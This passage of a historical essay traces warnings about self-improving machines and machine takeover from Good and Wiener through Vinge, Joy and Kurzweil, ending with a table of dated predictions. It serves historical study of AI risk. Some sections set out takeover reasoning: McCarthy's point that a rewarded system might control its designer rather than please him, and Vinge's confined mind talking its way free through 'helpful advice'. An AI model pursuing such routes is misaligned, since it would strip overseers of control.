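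But Good also wrote that "the sign is uncertain", because the human race might become redundant. If the machine might be worth minus a megakeynes, a tiny chance of success no longer justifies the expense. The decision then depends on whether success is more likely to help people or to harm them, which Good did not estimate.

By 1970 Good was considering what would be left if people died out. According to the passage in lukeprog, he thought a society of machines would carry on in a complex and interesting way, but that it would all apparently be pointless with nobody there to be interested. George Eliot had imagined much the same planet in 1879. Good added that if the machines were not conscious, their world would have zero value. He considered this preferable to the negative value of many human societies, in which most people had lived in misery while a few lived in luxury. The comparison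 makes extinction look better than it should, because it includes only the worst human societies and leaves out the better ones that people might have built.

Good appears to have become more pessimistic in old age. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him an award and asked him for a biography, which he wrote in the third person but did not read out at the ceremony. After he died in 2009, his long-time assistant, Leslie Pendleton, gave a copy to Barrat, and this account relies on the passage Barrat quoted. In it, Good recalled the opening sentence of the 1965 paper as what he had said during the Cold War, but he now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought rivalry between countries made it impossible to keep machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

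Barrat calls this a U-turn, which is a little too strong, because Good wrote only that he suspected it and had named extermination as a possible result as early as 1959. His view of rival governments had changed most. In 1962 he had expected the American and Russian machines to settle the matter between themselves at a summit conference, and in 1970 he had discussed a scheme for "press-button peace" through computerised co-operation between countries. By 1998 he thought competition between countries would prevent anyone from stopping.

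## How did other scientists and the press respond?

Newspapers covered Wiener's lecture of December 1959. A clipping in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* has the headline "Machines That Think Held Evil". According to Pessimists Archive, reporters presented Wiener as a better-educated Samuel Butler. In 1960 another paper ran a headline about IBM's experts, who saw no threat of electronic brains taking over. These clippings show that the warning reached the public, but not how many people read or believed it.

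### Fortune's three fears

The American business magazine *Fortune* gave the subject much more space in October 1964. Gilbert Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, listed three fears, in this order:

- Computers will cause more unemployment than the free-enterprise system can cope with.
- Computers will become so intelligent, and even creative, that most people will have a humiliatingly inferior place in the world.
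- Computers will make some decisions so neatly that people will leave the important ones to them as well, including moral and social ones.

Burck dismissed the fear of unemployment in a few lines because the magazine had already covered it. He added that handing decisions to machines would hardly matter if they surpassed people, since their judgement would be better too. Wiener's work suggests otherwise, because a machine can be better than people at reaching a goal and still have the wrong goal.

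Burck quoted Allen Newell and Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology, who expected a program that could do practically everything a human brain does. Simon stood by his 1957 forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Marvin Minsky thought computers would be smarter than people in many ways within thirty years.

Arthur Samuel provided most of the reassurance. He expected programs that would tell one machine how to design and build "a second and more powerful machine", which is the process Good feared. But he insisted that people would first have to show the machine how to proceed, so their understanding would have to grow and they would stay in control. His own checkers program is evidence against this claim, because it learned things he did not foresee.

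Samuel allowed one possible exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently, but he thought nobody knew enough about the brain's connections to build one. Burck added that the parts would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. At those prices, his own figures of 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each come to about $10.5 billion, so the published estimate was roughly a hundred million times too high.

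Burck also quoted critics. The psychologist Ulric Neisser pointed out that people pursue many motives at once, while a computer works only on the problem it has. He thought this narrow focus did no harm in technical work but mattered a great deal in military or government decisions. David Johnson and Arthur Kobler had warned in *Science* that a computer might plan a highway from physical measurements without accounting for its ugliness, and that military systems might react before the people nominally in charge had time to decide.

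Burck called such warnings one-sided. He argued that competition would protect business, because a company that left its judgement to a machine would lose to smarter rivals. He did not mention Wiener, who had died that March, or Good.

### Why unemployment drew more attention

On 22 March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of activists, writers and academics, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called "The Triple Revolution". Its members included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the student activist Tom Hayden. The memorandum described revolutions in nuclear weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines.

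The committee argued that cybernation was breaking the link between jobs and income. Machines could produce almost unlimited goods with less and less labour, but people without wages could not buy them. The official unemployment rate had stayed at or above 5.5 per cent during the 1960s, and was about 30 per cent for Black teenagers. The official count of unemployed people was 4 million, but the committee estimated that more than 8 million people wanted jobs and did not have them. It proposed giving every family an adequate income as a right.

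The memorandum called for more cybernation, with democratic planning, and suggested that the government use its licensing powers to regulate the speed of change. It was not about machines taking control.

On 9 March, two weeks before the committee wrote to him, President Johnson had proposed a national commission on automation in his *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker* (1964). The White House answered the committee's letter shortly after receiving it, as the committee's pamphlet records.

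Unemployment was an easier political issue than machine takeover, which had no victims to identify or help through legislation. The government counted the unemployed every month, trade unions and civil rights groups could speak for them, and Congress could fund schools, housing or public works.

The evidence that computers caused unemployment was still weak. Too little spending in the economy can also cause high unemployment, and the American rate fell below 4 per cent in 1966 even though companies kept buying computers. Unemployment was easier to measure and act on than a takeover by machines, but that did not make the forecast of job losses correct.

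### Voices outside the AI laboratories

Howard Campaigne, a mathematician at the US National Security Agency, knew Good's argument and was not alarmed by it. In *Time Is*, a paper he read to a military electronics conference in September 1964, he repeated Good's idea that a machine with no limit on its learning would be the last invention people need to make, but left out Good's condition that the machine be docile. He did not expect faster computers alone to lead to such a machine, and thought better programs and easier communication with people would help more. He said that if anyone could build a thinking machine, then somebody must, as "a matter of self-respect", and compared it to climbing Everest.

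The British author C. Maxwell Cade thought competition between nations was a reason to expect somebody to build a superhumanly intelligent machine. In a 1966 passage that lukeprog reproduces, he argued that a government with such a machine would get worse political and economic advice if it restricted the machine's information, but would practically surrender the country to the machine's judgement if it did not. A country led by such a machine would soon dominate the others, however, so each major nation would have to choose between "mechanical ministers" and domination by countries that already had them. Cade thought this would end with a single authority ruling the Earth.

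Burck expected competition to hurt anyone who handed decisions to a machine, whereas Cade expected it to hurt anyone who did not. Burck is right while the machine's judgement is worse than people's, because competition then protects human control. Once the machine's judgement is better, competition works against human control, as Cade expected. Cade's argument does not depend on the machine improving itself or wanting power. Its weakest step is the claim that intelligent leadership would quickly bring world domination, since a small or poor country might remain weak however well a machine governed it.

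In 1974 Julius Lukasiewicz, an engineer in Canada, repeated Good's idea almost word for word. He wrote that human survival might depend on building an ultraintelligent machine early, or that the machine might take over and make people redundant. He also wrote that a "merely intelligent man" was unlikely ever to predict what such a machine would do. This unpredictability could be a reason for caution, but Lukasiewicz makes no recommendation in the passage lukeprog quotes.

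### What leading AI researchers wrote

Several pioneers accepted that machines would surpass people. J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who later directed government funding for computer research, wrote in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) that it was worth conceding "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone". He was more interested in the long period before then, when people and computers would think together.

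In 1960, Simon asked, as an economist, whether machines would manage corporations. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, attributes Simon's answer to comparative advantage. Even if a machine does every task better than a person, it makes sense to use the machine where its lead is largest and the person where that lead is smallest. This argument is about how work is divided, not about who will give the orders or whether the work left to people will pay enough to live on.

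Minsky's view was the closest to Good's. In Scientific American in 1966, he explained that a program with a model of its own workings could use its problem-solving ability to improve itself. He wrote that existing programs could improve only programs much simpler than themselves, but that "a rapid evolutionary process" would begin once programs were capable of real self-improvement. He left open whether people could keep "some sort of control of the machines, assuming that we would want to".

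Minsky's reported timetable later shortened to three to eight years for a machine with average human intelligence, according to the journalist Brad Darrach (1970). Darrach was recounting what Minsky had told him, so his report is weaker evidence of Minsky's views than Minsky's own article.

The most exact statement of the danger is in a private letter that John McCarthy sent from Stanford University to Donald Michie on 21 April 1972. In it, McCarthy described what he would say at a conference Michie was organising. Michie directed research on machine intelligence at Edinburgh and had been a close friend of Good's at Bletchley Park.

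McCarthy thought people could probably write programs more intelligent than themselves in every way, though it might take five years or five hundred. He expected that once a machine equaled a person, the next generation of computers would make it much more intelligent. He argued that robots would not develop a human desire for power unless somebody deliberately programmed it into them.

McCarthy then made an exception for systems that improved themselves in ways people did not understand, which he said "may be dangerous". If a designer rewarded such a system by pressing a button, controlling him might be easier for it than pleasing him. The pleasure key on Turing's machine could cause the same problem. This weakens McCarthy's point about power, because a machine could seek power without being programmed to want it if controlling people were the easiest way to achieve its goals.

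McCarthy considered the existing efforts of this kind "too primitive to be dangerous". He thought policy could wait until people knew more, because anyone who understood intelligence well enough to build it would also understand the consequences. This argument holds only if people build intelligence by understanding it, as he favoured, and not by letting a system improve itself. Waiting is also risky if machines go from human to far greater intelligence in one generation of computers. McCarthy ended by doubting that the conference would be useful.

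Ten men, mostly AI researchers, met at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como in June 1972. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) reconstructs the meeting from archives. The group discussed the risks that people would lose control through an "inability to understand complex systems", that machine intelligence would help "political megalomaniacs", and that international competition in the field would be cut-throat. As safeguards, it considered state monitoring of access to large databases and research on programs that could understand other programs. But in its signed conclusion, the group asked for no action and said that machine intelligence needed more time to develop.

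A poll in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) suggests that the field was divided over the danger. Michie questioned 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Of those who answered a question about machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called the risk "negligible", most of the others called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming". Michie did not report how many skipped the question, so the proportions may not represent the whole group.

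### The Soviet debate

In the Soviet Union the argument began as propaganda, as Gerovitch (2015) describes in the Nautilus article *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union*. In January 1950 *Time* ran a cover showing a computer, with the question "Can Man Build a Superman?" That May, Boris Agapov, science editor of the *Literary Gazette*, replied with an article scorning American enthusiasm for such machines. Soviet computer specialists professed support for the campaign against cybernetics but kept building military systems based on its principles. Even the phrase "logical operations" was risky, because it could imply that machines think.

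Soviet critics also used Wiener's warnings against him. He had feared factories without workers, but *Cybernetics in the Soviet Union*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, recounts that they accused him of wanting such factories because machines don't strike or start revolutions.

The official Soviet view of cybernetics changed after Stalin's death. Gerovitch's *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak* traces how the field went from a "reactionary pseudoscience" to a movement for reforming Soviet science, then to "science in the service of communism" by the early 1960s and a shallow fashion by the end of the decade.

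Once the subject was respectable, scientists and philosophers could argue about whether machines think. Kirtchik's *The Soviet scientific programme on AI* describes a 1961 lecture in which the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov argued that artificial life and intelligence were possible in principle, though he called himself "a big sceptic" in practice. The philosopher Evald Ilyenkov objected that a machine cannot think on its own, because thinking is a social activity that people have developed over generations.

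Anatoly Dneprov, an engineer and writer, used a 1961 story to argue against the idea that machines can think, on the grounds that imitating thought is not the same as thinking. In the story, 1,400 young mathematicians in a stadium pass 0s and 1s to one another according to fixed rules. After several hours they learn that they have translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian, though none of them knew what they were doing.

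Even if he was right, machines are not necessarily harmless. The people in the stadium did translate the sentence, and a machine that plans an economy or a war without understanding anything could still outdo the people who rely on it. Soviet AI specialists generally saw computers as tools for human thought. Meanwhile, leading cyberneticians proposed a national computer network to manage the economy. They never built it as planned, but their proposal resembled the planning machine that Ashby had expected people to depend on.

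### Why did the warnings change so little?

The simplest explanation is that no machine was capable enough to be dangerous. In 1964 the best chess programs played little better than an advanced novice, according to Burck, and both Minsky and McCarthy said there was no immediate danger because existing programs were so weak. This would also explain why military and computer experts were, as Burck reported, already studying machines that react too fast, since existing computers could cause that problem. But the weakness of the machines is a better reason for not restricting research than for not preparing. Good had called for an association to study the safeguards precisely because the machine did not yet exist.

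Computer makers also had an interest in calming people. Samuel worked for IBM, whose chairman, Thomas Watson Jr., served on the automation commission. According to the commission's report, *Technology and the American Economy*, Watson dissociated himself from any recommendations about computers because IBM sold them.

Powell makes a stronger case about the researchers. Michie first planned his conference around threats, under the title "The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker". "Responsibility" later became "implications", and the programme grew to include benefits. Meanwhile, the mathematician James Lighthill was preparing a report for the British government that criticised Michie's research and threatened his funding. Powell concludes that it was disingenuous to claim that 1972 was "too early" to speculate, and that the claim came partly from fear for funding and partly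 from the researchers' faith in their own work. She leaves open how much each contributed.

The timing supports her, but Michie's later conduct shows that money was not his only concern. He asked for £4,000 for a two-year study and tried to hold further conferences in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but could not find enough funding or participants for them. Researchers could also gain from making machines sound powerful, as Simon and Minsky did, so self-interest explains their silence about safeguards better than it explains their forecasts.

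The third possible explanation is that the warnings lost their audience when cybernetics declined. In *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015), as quoted in a British Society for Literature and Science review, the historian Ronald Kline describes the field's "rise, fall, and reinvention" between the late 1940s and the 1970s. In the early 1950s people thought the subject almost magical, but by the late 1960s the hope that it would unite the sciences had faded, according to a review of the book in Technology and Society. Cybernetics did get some official support from the Central Intelligence Agency, which created the American Society for Cybernetics in 1964 because it feared a "cybernetics gap" with the Soviet Union, according to *A Coming of (Information) Age Story* in Issues in Science and Technology.

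Meanwhile, AI had gained money and prestige. Minsky's *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* acknowledged support from the US Army, Navy and Air Force, whereas Wiener refused military funding. According to *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, in Communications of the ACM, four of the first ten people to win the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, were AI specialists.

This shift may have narrowed what AI researchers read. Michie circulated Good's 1965 paper before the Serbelloni meeting, but Powell lists Wiener's 1960 paper among the other works Michie could have drawn on. Still, the main ideas reached the new field, since Minsky and McCarthy both wrote about self-improving machines. The Soviet case is further evidence against this explanation. AI research there officially remained part of cybernetics until the mid-1980s, yet its specialists came to see computers as tools and so saw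 no takeover to guard against.

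## Who repeated the warning from the 1970s to the rise of social media?

After the early 1970s, AI researchers, engineers and science-fiction writers continued to write about self-improving machines, but only some of them meant it as a warning. Of the five best known, Bill Joy feared the outcome, while Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil mostly welcomed it. Vernor Vinge both dreaded it and found it wonderful. Ray Solomonoff mainly wanted to know how fast it would happen.

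### Solomonoff's equations

Ray Solomonoff studied how machines can draw general conclusions from data. He attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting, according to *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* (Grace Solomonoff, 2026). Nearly thirty years later, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) listed the milestones he still expected, including a machine that could usefully work on improving itself. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had tried and failed to get their General Problem Solver to improve its own methods. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko had done well in several fields but could not find good rules of thumb for itself.

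The later milestones were a machine about as capable as one person in fields such as mathematics and science, then one as capable as all computer scientists together, and then one many times more capable than that. Solomonoff estimated how quickly the last steps would happen by assuming that computer scientists make computing cheaper, which lets people buy more artificial computer scientists.

Let c be the size of the whole community, human and artificial, with the human part counted as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and let R be the yearly spending on artificial scientists. Then

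dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The first equation means that the community grows by whatever the money buys. The second means that computing gets cheaper at a percentage rate proportional to the number of scientists. Solomonoff assumed that a community of size 1 would halve the cost every four years, which makes A about 0.173. Together the equations give

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The square makes this growth faster than exponential. An exponentially growing quantity always takes the same time to double and never becomes infinite. Here each doubling eventually takes about half as long as the one before, so c becomes infinite at a definite date.

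If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys the equivalent of the whole human community, and c becomes infinite in just over four and a half years. If R is 0.1, it takes about 11 years, and if R is 0.01, about 21 and a half. Cutting the budget by 99 per cent therefore makes the wait less than five times as long. When R is 0.1, the community takes nearly ten years to grow tenfold, and c becomes infinite only about 14 months later.

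Solomonoff guessed that hardware as powerful as a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the computer scientists, would have cost $100 billion then but only about $100 million in 2025. Spending a tenth of that cost, $10 million, each year from 2025 on gives R = 0.1 and puts the infinity in about 2036, if somebody has worked out the programs. He did not expect a real infinity, since infinities in science usually mean that the equations have stopped applying, but he thought the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years.

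Good left open whether each improvement would be large enough to keep an explosion going. Solomonoff assumed that it would, because in his second equation doubling the number of scientists always doubles the rate of progress, however many discoveries they have already made. His own figures give a reason to doubt this, because he treated the four-year halving time as steady even though the number of computer scientists had grown enormously since the 1950s.

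He expected the enlarged community to produce a century's worth of inventions in a year. People had used nuclear energy badly even with decades to think about it, so he wanted the machines to explain each new technology and predict its social effects. He thought people would be foolish to use a technology that the machines could not make understandable. He did not discuss machines taking control, and he ended by predicting a future "far more exciting than the wildest eras of the past".

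### Moravec's heirs

Moravec, who directed a robot laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, opened his book *Mind Children* (1988) by predicting that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years. Kirkus Reviews quoted this prediction at the start of its review.

His forecast depended on an estimate of the brain's computing power. Biologists understood the circuits of the retina fairly well, so he compared them with computer programs that detect edges and motion, and concluded that a computer would need a billion calculations a second to match the retina. He scaled this up to the whole brain and got ten trillion. The estimate assumes that the rest of the brain works about as efficiently as the retina, which nobody knew to be true.

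In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) predicted that robots would have roughly the brainpower of a reptile by 2010, learn from pleasure and pain signals by 2020, rehearse their actions in a simulated world by 2030 and reason by 2040. After 2050, they could replace people in every essential task.

Human culture already changes much faster than human genes, and Moravec expected machines eventually to carry it on without people. He called this a "genetic takeover", and it included the machines' own "increasingly rapid self-improvement". In his 1991 essay, the machines expand into space and pay for the Earth to be a nature preserve, where people live on. People who do not want to be left behind can have a robot surgeon replace their brains with a computer simulation, layer by layer, while they are awake.

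In *No Loyalty to DNA*, a review for *The New Yorker*, Leithauser (1989) called the book thought-provoking on every page but suggested that its cheerfulness was undeserved. He pointed out that if people made themselves immortal in this way, the human species might cease to exist.

Moravec later explained how people might die out. In a passage from his next book, *Robot*, which Joy quotes, robot companies compete for matter, energy and space, outbidding people until they can no longer afford to live. This could happen without the machines hating anyone or seizing power. Moravec compared it to the northern mammals that drove out most of South America's marsupials after a land bridge joined the continents. He wrote that governments could prevent it, perhaps for a long while, by taxing the robots' output to support people. Moravec did not regret the prospect. The Futurist (1999) reported that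 he found it natural for robots to surpass people and thought of them as children.

### Vinge's singularity

Vinge first wrote about the singularity in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983 (Vinge, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*). He made the full argument ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. He predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. A friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge also gave fixed dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

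He saw four ways it could happen:

- Somebody builds a computer that is "awake" and more intelligent than any person.
- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman intelligence.
- The connection between people and computers becomes so close that the users themselves count as superhuman.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human brain.

Vinge was more confident because he saw several routes. But the first three all depend largely on better computer hardware, so they could easily fail together. He based his dates mainly on the steady improvement in hardware that Moravec had charted.

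Vinge explained the expected speed by comparing people with other animals. Animals usually adapt no faster than natural selection, because each solution has to be tried out in the world. People can ask "what if?" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. A superhuman intelligence would run such simulations faster still and could use them to design an even more intelligent successor in less time. Vinge thought this might surprise even the researchers who caused it, and that the world could be unrecognisable within a month or two, or even a day or two.

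The comparison gives a reason to expect faster progress, but not within days, since some experiments cannot be done by simulation. Vinge also acknowledged that he could be wrong if single nerve cells did far more computing than most researchers believed, because the hardware of the early 1990s might then be ten billion times too weak to match a brain. In that case, he would expect hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s, because chip design would become too complicated for people and no machine would be able to take it over.

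#### Why he thought nobody could stop it

Vinge wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a law against such advances would only ensure that someone else made them first. C. Maxwell Cade had said much the same about rival nations in 1966.

The engineer Eric Drexler, who popularised nanotechnology, had suggested in 1986 that people could use superhuman machines safely by confining them or building rules into them. Vinge rejected both ideas. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house and having only limited contact with their masters, who think a million times more slowly. A minute for the masters would be nearly two years for the prisoner. Over years of his own time, the prisoner could surely think of "helpful advice" that would also happen to set him free.

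The prisoner's masters let him out themselves when they follow his advice. They would be safe if they ignored everything he said, but then they would have no reason to keep him. However, a fast thinker cannot work out everything from inside a house, and he may lack facts about his masters. They could also accept only answers they can check, such as mathematical proofs. Vinge's example is therefore good evidence that a confined machine would be dangerous as a general adviser, but not that confinement could never work.

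The prisoner in the example is only a fast human mind, which Vinge called "weak superhumanity". He thought "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind, would be a much greater change. A dog's mind running at high speed for a thousand years might never have a human insight, and people might likewise be unable to understand a strongly superhuman machine's advice well enough to check it.

Vinge argued that any built-in rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less capable than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the dangerous machines. His argument depends on safety always reducing ability, but safety can sometimes increase it, as good brakes allow a train to run faster. Customers might well also pay more for a machine that reliably does what they want.

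#### What he hoped for

Vinge had hoped that what he called intelligence amplification would be a safer route. He meant people becoming more capable by working closely with computers, whereas Ashby's intelligence amplifier was a machine. Vinge suggested chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, better portable devices, and treating the Internet as a combined human and machine tool. He expected amplification to be easier than building a mind from nothing.

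Vernor Vinge was no longer sure that amplifying human intelligence would be safer than building a machine intelligence. One of his reviewers pointed out that it could create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that a mind built from scratch might be kinder, because people have inherited a deadly attitude to competition.

Vinge considered human extinction possible but not necessarily the worst outcome, because machines might treat people as people treat animals. At best, people would become their own successors and live as long as they liked. But a mind that lived for thousands of years would have to keep growing, and would eventually have little in common with the person it had been. He concluded that the new era would be too different to fit the usual ideas of good and evil. This makes him hard to class as either fearful or hopeful, although he admitted he would be more comfortable if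 the new era were a thousand years away instead of twenty.

### Joy's case for giving up research

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) dates his alarm to 1998, when he met Kurzweil in a hotel bar and heard him argue that people would soon become robots or merge with them. Kurzweil gave him a book, in which Joy found a disturbing passage about people who gradually become so dependent on machines that switching them off "would amount to suicide". He then discovered that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy thought Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the passage, which repeats the fear of dependence found in Butler, Forster and Ashby.

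Joy added a comparison between robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. All three could produce things that copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons also require rare materials and large facilities, but he expected the new technologies to require little more than knowledge, so that small groups or even individuals could use them.

He therefore feared uncontrolled reproduction more than self-improvement. He expected computers by 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, and thought that might be enough for an intelligent robot. It would then be "only a small step", he thought, to robots that make evolved copies of themselves. The step is larger than he suggested, because a robot that reproduced without help would also need mines, power stations and chip factories. Von Neumann had deliberately left out of his design how the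 parts would be made.

Joy considered and rejected defensive shields. Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system to protect living things from runaway nanotechnology, but Joy feared it might attack the living things. The only realistic choice he saw was "relinquishment", which meant giving up research that was too dangerous.

Joy's precedent was biological weapons, which the United States had abandoned without waiting for anyone else. International conventions on biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. This is a useful answer to Vinge because it shows that countries can give up a weapon despite competition. But the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and secretly kept a large biological weapons programme. Joy acknowledged that companies were developing the new technologies for profit, so inspectors would have to examine commercial secrets on an unprecedented scale.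 He wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it.

### Kurzweil's hope of merging with machines

Kurzweil, the inventor of a reading machine for the blind, shared some of Joy's fears. Kurzweil (2000) wrote in *Promise and Peril* that he often defended Joy against people who thought the dangers impossible. But he rejected Joy's remedy of relinquishment because nanotechnology was the result of many separate efforts to make things smaller, and no one could cancel them all as a single project. He argued that a ban would drive the work underground and leave it to the least responsible people. Max More, a founder of the transhumanist magazine *Extropy*, was harsher. In *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, he called global relinquishment obviously unrealistic and complained that Joy had not learned what people like More had been saying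 for twelve years.

Kurzweil preferred narrower bans, such as one on machines that can reproduce in the natural environment. He also favoured a design in which machines must get the instructions for copying themselves from a secure central computer. In von Neumann's terms, each machine would have the constructor but not the description. This design could restrain a simple replicator, but it would do little against an intelligent machine that could write its own description.

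Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that people could manage such dangers. He said the harm viruses did was less than a thousandth of the good that computers and networks did. This is only partly reassuring, because viruses are much less intelligent than the people who write antivirus software, while a self-improving machine might be more intelligent than those trying to stop it.

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, described the singularity as the point at which people transcend their biological limits. The encyclopedia article *Technological singularity* gives his predicted date as about 2045. He based his forecast on what he called the law of accelerating returns, under which the rate of technological progress doubles every decade. He calculated that the twenty-first century would produce roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. That figure applies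 each decade's final rate to the whole decade, while a smooth doubling gives about 15,000 years. A more important issue than this difference is the assumption that a single number can measure progress in general.

Kurzweil wrote that growth was approaching the "knee of the curve", where an exponential trend suddenly becomes noticeable. An exponential curve has no such point, because it grows by the same percentage everywhere, and the apparent bend moves when the graph's scale changes. Unlike steady exponential growth, Solomonoff's equations single out a particular date. Kurzweil acknowledged that his growth rates would remain finite and would only seem to break the course of history.

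He answered the fear of takeover by saying that people would merge with machines, so no separate machines would be left to take over. Butler had said something similar in 1865 when he described machines as limbs. Merging would prevent a takeover only if people could improve themselves as fast as others improved separate machines, and a machine is easier to redesign than a living brain. Joy doubted that anybody who moved into a machine would still be human.

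### How much came from cybernetics?

Vinge drew most clearly on the earlier scientists. He quoted Good's 1965 argument at length, as well as Ulam's recollection of von Neumann. Although he could not find the source, he also remembered hearing in the 1960s of Good's rule, "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors". He therefore knew something of Good's ideas long before he published his own on the singularity. He complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences, which is fair to the 1965 paper, but Good had mentioned human extermination in 1959.

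In his 1991 essay, Moravec cited Wiener's *Cybernetics* for its simple learning machines but not for its warnings. Joy mentioned neither Wiener nor Good. He took his ideas from Kurzweil, Moravec, Drexler and the historian George Dyson, whose book *Darwin Among the Machines* is named after Butler's letter. Kurzweil began his account of the singularity with von Neumann and thanked Moravec for checking his book.

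Solomonoff is the most likely of the five to have reached his conclusions independently, since he named none of the cyberneticians and his equations were new. But a missing citation proves little, and the Dartmouth proposal of 1955 had already listed self-improvement as a goal. The other four repeated or relied on one another or on Good, so the agreement among the five is weaker evidence than five independent conclusions would be.

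Later warnings largely omitted Wiener's main concern, that a machine may pursue a badly stated purpose too fast for anyone to correct it. Solomonoff, Vinge and Joy did not mention it.

### Did social media replace the worry?

People may have stopped worrying about self-improving machines once Facebook and its rivals became a more immediate concern. If so, the older fear should have been common before social media spread and declined afterwards.

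The warning does not seem to have been very common. Joy complained in 2000 that the public had hardly discussed the dangers, and that experts who knew about them dismissed them as nothing new. But the subject was still alive in 2011, when hundreds of millions of people were already on Facebook and Time explained Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's prediction to a general audience.

The warning became much more prominent in 2014. In May the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the AI researcher Stuart Russell wrote in *The Independent* that creating AI might be the last great event in human history unless people learned to avoid the risks. They credited Good with the idea of machines that repeatedly improve their own design. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* that summer, and in December Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence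 could end the human race.

The most useful count of press coverage is by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, who analysed thirty years of *New York Times* articles about AI. They found that discussion of AI rose sharply after 2009 and was consistently more hopeful than fearful, but that worry about losing control of AI grew towards the end of the period. If worry about social media had displaced this worry, it should have declined instead. However, the study covers only one newspaper, does not measure worry about social media, and ends in 2016. The loudest criticism of social media came later, especially after the 2018 scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had used the data of millions of Facebook users.

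Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults that year and found both kinds of worry. Respondents gave high priority to protecting privacy and stopping AI from spreading false and harmful content online. About 12 per cent thought that machines able to do nearly all human work would be extremely bad for humanity, possibly causing extinction. One survey cannot show whether one worry had grown at the expense of the other.

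No known data series tracks both worries from 2005 to 2020, so the claim remains unproven, and the evidence up to 2016 is against it. After that, social media may have drawn some attention away from self-improving machines, but it also gave people who feared them a new example. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell argued that programs built to maximise clicks had learned to change their users' preferences, because it is easier to predict what people with more predictable tastes will click on. This was Wiener's warning about machines that do exactly what people ask, applied to a learning machine that billions of people already used.

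## Which of the predictions have come true by the end of 2026?

Machines now do several of the things that early writers predicted, but few by the predicted date. The table lists predictions that had a date or can be checked. Where an author gave a number of years, the dates are counted from the year of the prediction.

| Who and when | Prediction | Date given | Outcome by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
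| Turing, 1950 | After five minutes of typed conversation, an average questioner has at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine | About 2000 | Late: a program managed it in a 2025 experiment |
| Turing, 1952 | A machine stands a chance with no questions barred | 2052 or later | Not yet due |
| Simon, 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Thirty years late: a computer beat the champion in 1997 |
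| Good, 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | About 1972 to 1989 | Missed |
| Friends of Wiener, 1960 | A machine plays master chess | 1970 to 1985 | Correct: 1983 |
| Good, 1962 | Machines design better machines, and science advances explosively | 1978 | Missed |
| Good, 1962 | People can program in ordinary language if and only if machine translation is nearly perfect | None | Roughly right |
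| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not | 2000 | Missed |
| Minsky, as reported in 1970 | A machine with average human intelligence | 1973 to 1978 | Missed |
| Moravec, 1991 | Robots that reason | 2040 | Not yet due, but programs without bodies already reason |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence | 2023, or 2030 at the latest | First date missed, second not yet due |
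| Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity | About 2045 | Not yet due |

Eight of these predictions gave a date that has passed, and only the one about master chess came true by its date. The other seven gave dates that were too early. Three of those seven are Good's, so the failures are not all independent.

Turing's 1950 forecast came true about 25 years late. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran five-minute conversations in which each questioner typed to a person and a program at once. When they told the model GPT-4.5 to adopt a particular personality, questioners took it for the human 73 per cent of the time and identified it correctly only 27 per cent of the time.

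### Master chess

Wiener reported that friends working on chess programs expected them to reach master level in 10 to 25 years. He added that he was no chess expert and would not guess. His friends' forecast came true in 1983, when the United States Chess Federation gave the title of master to Belle, a machine Ken Thompson and Joe Condon had built at Bell Laboratories.

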